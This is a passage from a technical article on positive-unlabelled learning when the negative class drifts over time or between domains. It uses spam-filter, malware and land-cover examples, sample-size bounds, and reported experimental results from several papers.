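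The learner that picks whichever filter accepts the least of the pool can fail here. In the length example, suppose half of the pool consists of automatic log files, all longer than any email. The filter "62 and above" accepts every log file and 38 per cent of the emails, or 69 per cent of the pool. The filter "99 and below" accepts 99 per cent of the emails but no log files, or 49.5 per cent of the pool. The learner picks the second filter and again has an error of 61 per cent on real mail.

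Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the search. After each round, the learner keeps only the part of the pool that the last classifier accepted, and at the end it accepts only what every round's classifier accepts. In the example, the first round removes the log files. In the second round, "62 and above" accepts fewer of the remaining emails than "99 and below", so the learner picks it. The final filter flags ranks 62 to 99, with an error of 3 per cent. This filter needs two cut-offs, so it is not in the original family. Lee and colleagues show that no learner restricted to the family succeeds in every such case.

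The method takes about d/(εσ)^(2q) examples of each kind. For ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, that is 1,600·d if q = 1 and 2.56 million·d if q = 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For q = 1, the number falls to about d/ε if, in addition, no region is much more common in the pool than in the target. It is not known whether d/ε² examples are necessary without this extra condition.

Even with enough examples, the computation can be slow. Lee and colleagues' algorithm fits polynomials, and its running time typically grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. They cite a lower bound showing that a broad class of algorithms can't avoid this for general families. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies how much computation is needed when the pool is compared with a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. The amount depends on how many moments (the mean, the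 variance and so on) the positives can share with the Gaussian. The more they share, the harder it is to tell the positives apart from the background.

### Fixed negatives

There appears to be no published finite-sample bound for the setting with fixed negatives, two unlabelled pools and arbitrary positive shift. Mansouri and Ben-David list Hammoudeh and Lowd's theorems among earlier results that establish consistency, which does not determine how many examples are enough.

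A simple bound does follow from standard arguments if both class priors are known exactly. Let F(q) be the share of a distribution q that a filter flags. The two subtractions then give the filter's target error as

π_T − F(u_T) + 2κ·(F(u_S) − π_S·F(p_S)), where κ = (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S).

For the filter that flags only invoices, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 × 0.833 × 0.06 = 0.1, the correct value. The learner has to measure three shares in the formula. With about d/η² examples from each of the three distributions, all three measurements will probably be within η of their true values for every filter in the family at once. The estimated error is then off by at most (1 + 2κ(1 + π_S))·η, and the true error of the filter with the lowest estimate is at most twice that amount above the lowest true error in the family.

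In the mailbox example, the factor in front of η is 3.3. If 90 per cent of last year's mail had been spam, the factor would be 20, and the same guarantee would take about 36 times as many examples. The number of examples still grows only as d/ε², even when the classes overlap. No weight ratio or distance term appears, because the formula doesn't compare source positives with target positives.

This argument assumes that the learner finds the exact filter with the lowest estimated error rate, which is often computationally infeasible. It does not cover errors in the priors, or networks trained with a smoother loss and absolute values, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments. It would guarantee little for large networks anyway, because their VC dimension can far exceed the number of examples. Experimental results like those described earlier are the best available guide for such networks.

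## Temporal drift and domain shift when the negatives also change

The methods for fixed negatives and the sample-size bound just given assume that legitimate mail has the same distribution this year as last year. That is never exactly true outside a designed experiment. The harm from a change depends mostly on which negatives change and how rare the positives are.

### Later, or somewhere else

The two accounts of spam described earlier differed because one compared years and the other compared organisations. The same distinction matters for other tasks.

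| Task | Later, in the same place | Elsewhere, at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam changes quickly, one person's legitimate mail slowly | The same spam may arrive, but legitimate mail differs between organisations |
| Malware | Malware changes quickly, and updates change ordinary programs | Ordinary programs differ with the software an organisation uses |
| Man-made land cover | Seasons change the natural terrain, while roads mostly stay | Roads differ between countries, while terrain near the border is similar |
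| Medical records | A new disease changes the ill more than the healthy | Patients, equipment and recording habits differ, so both classes change |

For land cover, unlike spam, the assumption that the negative distribution stays fixed is easier to defend across places than over time, as long as the satellite images come from the same season.

Drift over time is usually gradual, so a learner can choose recent source data and track the change as it happens. Moving to another hospital or company changes the distribution all at once, with no intermediate data.

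Work on drift in malware detection focuses mostly on the positives. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes to malware families as the main source of drift. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. *ADAPT* (2025) also identifies malware as the main driver, but adds that ordinary apps change too, as they gain new functions and the programming interfaces they use are updated. It calls the result "virtual drift", because the inputs change but their relation to the classes need not. The subtraction still goes wrong whenever the mix of negatives changes, even if every benign program remains recognisably benign.

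A fall in a malware detector's accuracy is not enough to tell whether the malware or the benign programs changed. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) defines a more specific measure. It finds the features that are significantly associated with malware or with benign programs in the training data, then checks whether each association has the same direction in the next month or quarter. This measure still doesn't separate changes in the two classes, because a feature can stop being typical of benign programs either when fewer of them have it or when more malware does. Comparing only benign programs from two dates would measure their change directly.

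### How far off the subtraction is

When legitimate mail changes from n_S to n_T, the subtraction leaves, as shown earlier,

π_T·p_T(x) + (1 − π_T)·(n_T(x) − n_S(x)).

The second term is the error. It sums to zero over all inputs, so the learner overestimates spam among the kinds of legitimate mail that have become more common and underestimates it among those that have become less common.

New negatives are weighted by the factor 1 − π_T, so when positives are rare, even a small new group of negatives can be almost as large as the whole positive class. If 1 per cent of network traffic is malicious and a new kind of normal traffic makes up 1 per cent of all normal traffic, the new kind is 0.99 per cent of all traffic, almost as much as the malicious traffic it is mistaken for.

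The filter flags a kind of email when u_T(x) > 2(1 − π_T)·n_S(x). It should use n_T(x) instead of n_S(x), so a decision is wrong only if u_T(x) lies between 2(1 − π_T)·n_S(x) and 2(1 − π_T)·n_T(x). Two variants of the mailbox illustrate this. In both, half of this year's mail is spam, and spam is 90 per cent fake invoices and 10 per cent newsletters, as before. In the first variant, more people get their bills by email. In the second, a lawful lottery has started emailing its customers. "Apparent spam" is what remains after the subtraction.

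| Kind of email | n_S | True spam | More bills: n_T | All mail | Apparent spam | Lawful lottery: n_T | All mail | Apparent spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Invoices | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Newsletters | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Personal mail | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

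With more bills, the best decision is still to flag only invoices, and the filter does so. Its error is 20 per cent, the lowest possible, because more real bills now look like fake ones. Only the learner's estimate of the error is wrong, because the subtraction gives zero.

When the lottery is lawful, the filter flags invoices and every lottery letter. Its error is 25 per cent, whereas a filter that flagged only invoices would have an error of 10 per cent. Ranking the mail by u_T(x)/n_S(x) doesn't help, because the ratio is infinite for lottery letters, so they rank first.

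When one kind of negative becomes rarer, the filter makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the owner's friends move to a messaging app, so that personal mail falls from 60 to 30 per cent of legitimate mail, and 70 per cent of spam now imitates personal mail. If personal-looking mail is then half of all mail, more than two-thirds of it is spam. The filter compares that half with last year's 60 per cent of legitimate mail and lets all the personal-looking mail through.

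The negative entries in the table are a warning, but this warning does not catch every change in legitimate mail. They appear where legitimate mail has shrunk and spam has not filled the gap. Legitimate newsletters shrank in both variants without producing a negative entry, because spam newsletters filled the gap exactly. Estimating π_T from the same data removes the warning. In the lottery variant, last year's legitimate mail could make up at most a third of this year's mail, so the estimate of π_T would be two-thirds. With that value no entry is negative, but the filter still flags the lottery letters.

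### Why a known class prior helps

The training formulas in Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods take absolute values, so they don't behave exactly like the plain subtraction. If a filter lets through all of last year's legitimate mail, the first part of PU2wUU's formula is zero when the filter flags exactly a share π_T of this year's mail. With a correct π_T, the formula therefore penalizes flagging too much.

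In the lottery variant, this happens to be enough. PU2wUU's estimated error is 10 per cent for flagging only invoices and 15 per cent for flagging lottery letters as well, so it chooses the right filter. If legitimate mail were instead 10 per cent lottery letters, 10 per cent bills, 25 per cent newsletters and 55 per cent personal mail, the estimates would be 10 and 5 per cent. PU2wUU would then wrongly choose to flag the letters too, so a small change in the negatives can do more harm than a large one.

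Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on deliberately shifted negatives. Each class consisted of two kinds of example, such as 8s and 9s as positives and 3s and 4s as negatives. In the target, both kinds of negative were equally common. In the source, they raised the share of one kind from half to all of the negatives. The positives did not change, and both class priors were one half.

With non-overlapping classes and unlimited data, the plain subtraction would fail abruptly once the rarer kind of negative fell below a quarter of the source negatives. The filter would then flag all negatives of that kind, for an error of 25 per cent, because each kind makes up a quarter of the target. In the experiments, all three methods were moderately robust on MNIST, newsgroup posts and CIFAR-10, except for PU2wUU on MNIST. PU2aPNU was in some cases almost as robust as importance weighting. Ordinary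 PU learning was also robust, as it should be when only the negatives change.

The formulas may explain why PU2aPNU did well. If the source contains no 4s, PU2wUU's estimated error is zero both for the correct classifier and for one that classifies 4s and 9s as positive and 3s and 8s as negative. A network could easily learn the second split because handwritten 4s resemble 9s, but its true error is 50 per cent. PU2aPNU rules out this split because it also counts labelled positives that the classifier misses. This cannot be the full explanation, because PURR's formula also gives the two classifiers the same estimated error, yet PURR held up better on MNIST.

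### Spam from 2005, mail from 2007

Both classes changed in the most realistic test, which used the 2005 spam and 2007 mail mentioned earlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd used 500 labelled spam emails from 2005 and 1,250 unlabelled emails from each year, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Half of the 2007 mail was spam. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Spam in the 2005 mail | PURR | PU2aPNU | PU2wUU | Weighting | Ordinary PU |
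|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26.5 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 28.6 | 25.1 | 34.6 | 40.5 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 38.5 | 41.1 |

The new methods had lower error in every row, and their error also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points compared with 10 to 11 for importance weighting.

A classifier trained on labelled 2007 mail had an error of 0.6 per cent. In the middle row, PU2wUU closed only about two-fifths of the gap between ordinary PU learning and that classifier, and still misclassified one email in four. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their methods as robust to some change in the negatives. They also say they did not intend the result as a usable spam filter, and its error rate is too high for that use.

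The change in legitimate mail is the most likely cause of the remaining error. Ordinary PU learning within the 2005 mail had an error of only 2.0 per cent, so the first step, identifying the 2005 legitimate mail, was not the cause. In the newsgroup experiments, which used the same text features but kept the negatives fixed, PU2wUU came within 5 points of the reference even when many or all target positives were of unseen kinds, compared with a gap of more than 24 points in the spam test. The comparison is imperfect, since the newsgroup tasks had twice as many unlabelled examples, and no run combined 2007 spam with 2005 legitimate mail.

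The result is also weak evidence about one person's mailbox over two years, because the test changed the organisation, from Enron to a university, as well as the date. The legitimate mail in a single mailbox would probably have changed much less in that time.

### Detecting a shift

Someone who suspects drift often has no fresh labels for measuring accuracy. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore uses only methods that analyse the data directly. According to the paper, abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring drift require more sophisticated methods.

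Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, divided malware samples into batches by date, clustered each batch, and used a measure of how well separated the clusters were to decide when drift had probably occurred. When they retrained only at those points, accuracy was generally within 1 per cent of that achieved by retraining at regular intervals, and far higher than without retraining. Since they clustered only malware, their method would not detect a change confined to benign programs.

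In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) treat detecting shifted images as a PU problem. Images from the original population are the labelled class, and a batch that mixes original and shifted images is the unlabelled pool. Their method, S-PUNA, works on features from a pretrained network. It first marks the unlabelled images nearest to the labelled ones as original and the farthest as shifted. It then repeatedly adds to each group the unlabelled images closest to it, and finally trains a classifier on the two groups.

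On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the shifted images included corrupted photographs, paintings and AI-generated pictures. When half of the batch was shifted, S-PUNA's average AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.906 for the best competing PU method, Dist-PU. When 5 per cent was shifted, S-PUNA's AUC fell to 0.916. On satellite images, which are closer to land-cover mapping, S-PUNA averaged 0.999, but those shifts were also artificial.

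These shifts were easier to detect than the paper's theory suggests. Gabetni and colleagues motivate the method by saying that original and shifted images have almost the same distribution. If that were true of the features they used, no detector could do much better than chance. Their detector caught 95 per cent of its targets with a false alarm rate of about 8.5 per cent, which is possible only if the two distributions differ greatly.

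Drift in a mailbox often makes familiar kinds of email more or less common, without making any single email look shifted. In the lawful lottery example, this year's lottery letters are not new, because lottery offers made up 36 per cent of last year's mail, compared with 15 per cent of this year's. Comparing this year's mail with the recovered legitimate mail would single out the lottery letters, but also the invoices. A detector can show that something has changed but not which class changed, for the same reason that recovery is impossible when both classes may change freely.

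A small audit can settle that question. If the owner checks randomly chosen emails until they find 59 legitimate ones, those 59 have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of any given kind that makes up 5 per cent of legitimate mail. If half the mail is spam, this takes about 118 checks.

### A few target examples with known proportions

The 2026 method by Kumagai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids assuming a type of shift by using two small target sets with different, known shares of positives, θ_a and θ_b. If a(x) and b(x) are the distributions of the two sets, then

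n_T(x) = (θ_a·b(x) − θ_b·a(x)) / (θ_a − θ_b),

and a similar formula gives p_T.

Suppose the owner has a public address, where 80 per cent of this year's mail is spam, and a private one, where 20 per cent is. In the lottery variant, lottery letters make up 6 per cent of the mail at the public address and 24 per cent at the private one. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.06)/0.6 = 0.3, which is the correct proportion of lottery letters in legitimate mail. The corresponding proportion in spam comes out as zero.

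The method makes no assumption about how the source and target differ, but it assumes that each class has the same distribution in both target sets. If the lottery wrote only to the private address, this assumption would be false and the algebra would not hold. Dividing by θ_a − θ_b also magnifies sampling errors when the two shares are close.

Small sets give noisy answers, so the method also uses the larger source sample, with a weight for each combination of input and class. Training minimises

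β·(risk on the target sets) + (1 − β)·(weighted risk on the source sets),

where validation data determine β. No weight can help with fake invoices or lawful lottery letters, because last year's mail contained neither. Everything the learner knows about them has to come from the target sets.

The experiments show the same dependence on overlap. In one MNIST task, where only a third of the kinds of digit in a target class had belonged to that class in the source, the method reached 74.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.2 for training on the target sets alone. The source data helped much more in the CIFAR-10 task described earlier, where at least half had. The method was best or statistically tied for best in six of seven tasks, but had the highest average in only three. It also needed 200 target examples for validation, in addition to the 100 to 300 used for training.

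Two of the datasets contained naturally occurring shifts. One task was to predict diabetes, with non-Hispanic white survey respondents as the source and other racial groups as the target. The other was to predict who receives food stamps, with source and target from different regions. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 12,000 source examples and 300 target examples.

| Task | With weights | Without weights | Source only | Target only |
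|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| Food stamps | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 63.1 |

In both cases, ignoring the shift worked as well as correcting for it. Either these shifts do little harm, or 300 weakly labelled examples are too few to correct for them.

Errors in the assumed shares matter more when some are too high and others too low. When each share was off by 19.5 percentage points in a random direction, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task with new kinds of image fell from 84.0 to 76.1 per cent. When all the shares were 19.5 points too high, it fell only to 82.3 per cent, because the difference between the shares was still correct.

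For PU learning, the natural choice is a few labelled positives from the target (θ_a = 1) and ordinary target unlabelled data (θ_b = π_T). *Importance-Weighted Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* develops a method for this case and reports that it outperformed existing methods on seven real-world datasets. In the mailbox example, a few dozen reports of this year's spam would contain invoices and probably newsletters but no lottery letters, which would show that the lottery letters are legitimate. This works only if the reports are a representative sample of this year's spam, which they would not be if users reported lottery letters out of habit.

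### Refreshing the source

The simplest way to reduce n_T − n_S without target labels is to use a more recent source. If legitimate mail drifts steadily in one direction, a month-old source leaves about a twelfth of the error of a year-old one. For seasonal changes, the same month of the previous year may be a better source than last month.

The filter's owner has to refresh the labelled positives along with the unlabelled pool. Suppose the owner replaces last year's pool with one from last month but keeps the old lottery spam as labels. Suppose also that 40 per cent of last month's mail is spam, already made up of fake invoices and newsletters, and that legitimate mail is unchanged from last year. The pool is then (0, 0.42, 0.22, 0.36). Subtracting 0.4·p_S and dividing by 0.6 gives (−0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6) as the estimate of legitimate mail. Invoices are half of this year's mail, which is less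 than 0.7, so the filter lets them all through. Replacing only the pool has made the filter miss all the spam.

In malware detection, experts usually label new samples periodically, often ones unlike the training data, and retrain the classifier on them. *Trident* describes this practice as effective but costly and slow. A cheaper option for PU learning is a regular supply of known negatives, such as newly vetted programs, which would replace the source data entirely.

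### Repeating the method year after year

With exact subtraction, using each year's output as the next year's source cannot replace new labels. Suppose the learner recovers this year's spam, treats it as labelled, and uses it to find the legitimate mail in this year's pool. The recovered spam is u_T − (1 − π_T)·n_S, so removing it from u_T leaves (1 − π_T)·n_S, which is last year's legitimate mail again. The estimate of n never changes, however often the owner repeats the procedure, and its error grows with the total drift since the last real labels.

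If the learner uses probabilities, it has to keep them between 0 and 1, and its estimate of legitimate mail can then only fall. The estimate falls for any kind of mail that is rarer this year than the old estimate implies, but it doesn't rise for a kind that is more common, because the learner attributes the excess to spam. A kind of legitimate mail that becomes rare for a year and then recovers will look partly like spam from then on.

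Treating the filter's decisions as labels is worse. In the original mailbox, where legitimate mail hasn't changed, the filter flags all invoices and passes everything else. The mail it passes is 40 per cent newsletters and 60 per cent personal mail. Suppose half the mail is spam again next year, but spammers have gone back to lottery offers. Invoices are then 5 per cent of all mail, and every one is a real bill. The filter still flags them, because the passed mail used as its sample of legitimate mail contains no bills. Its error is 10 per cent instead of 5. Later samples won't contain bills either, because the filter never passes one.

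Methods that assign their own labels therefore need a rule for when to stop. S-PUNA stops adding images when the spectral entropy of its shifted group falls, meaning that the group's variation has become less evenly spread over different directions. Gabetni and colleagues take this as a sign that original images have begun to contaminate the group, and state a lemma that a small amount of contamination always lowers the entropy. The lemma cannot hold as generally as stated. If the shifted images vary mostly along one direction and the contaminating images differ from them along another, contamination spreads the variation more evenly and the entropy rises. The rule may still work on typical image features, but it cannot replace an occasional check against real labels.
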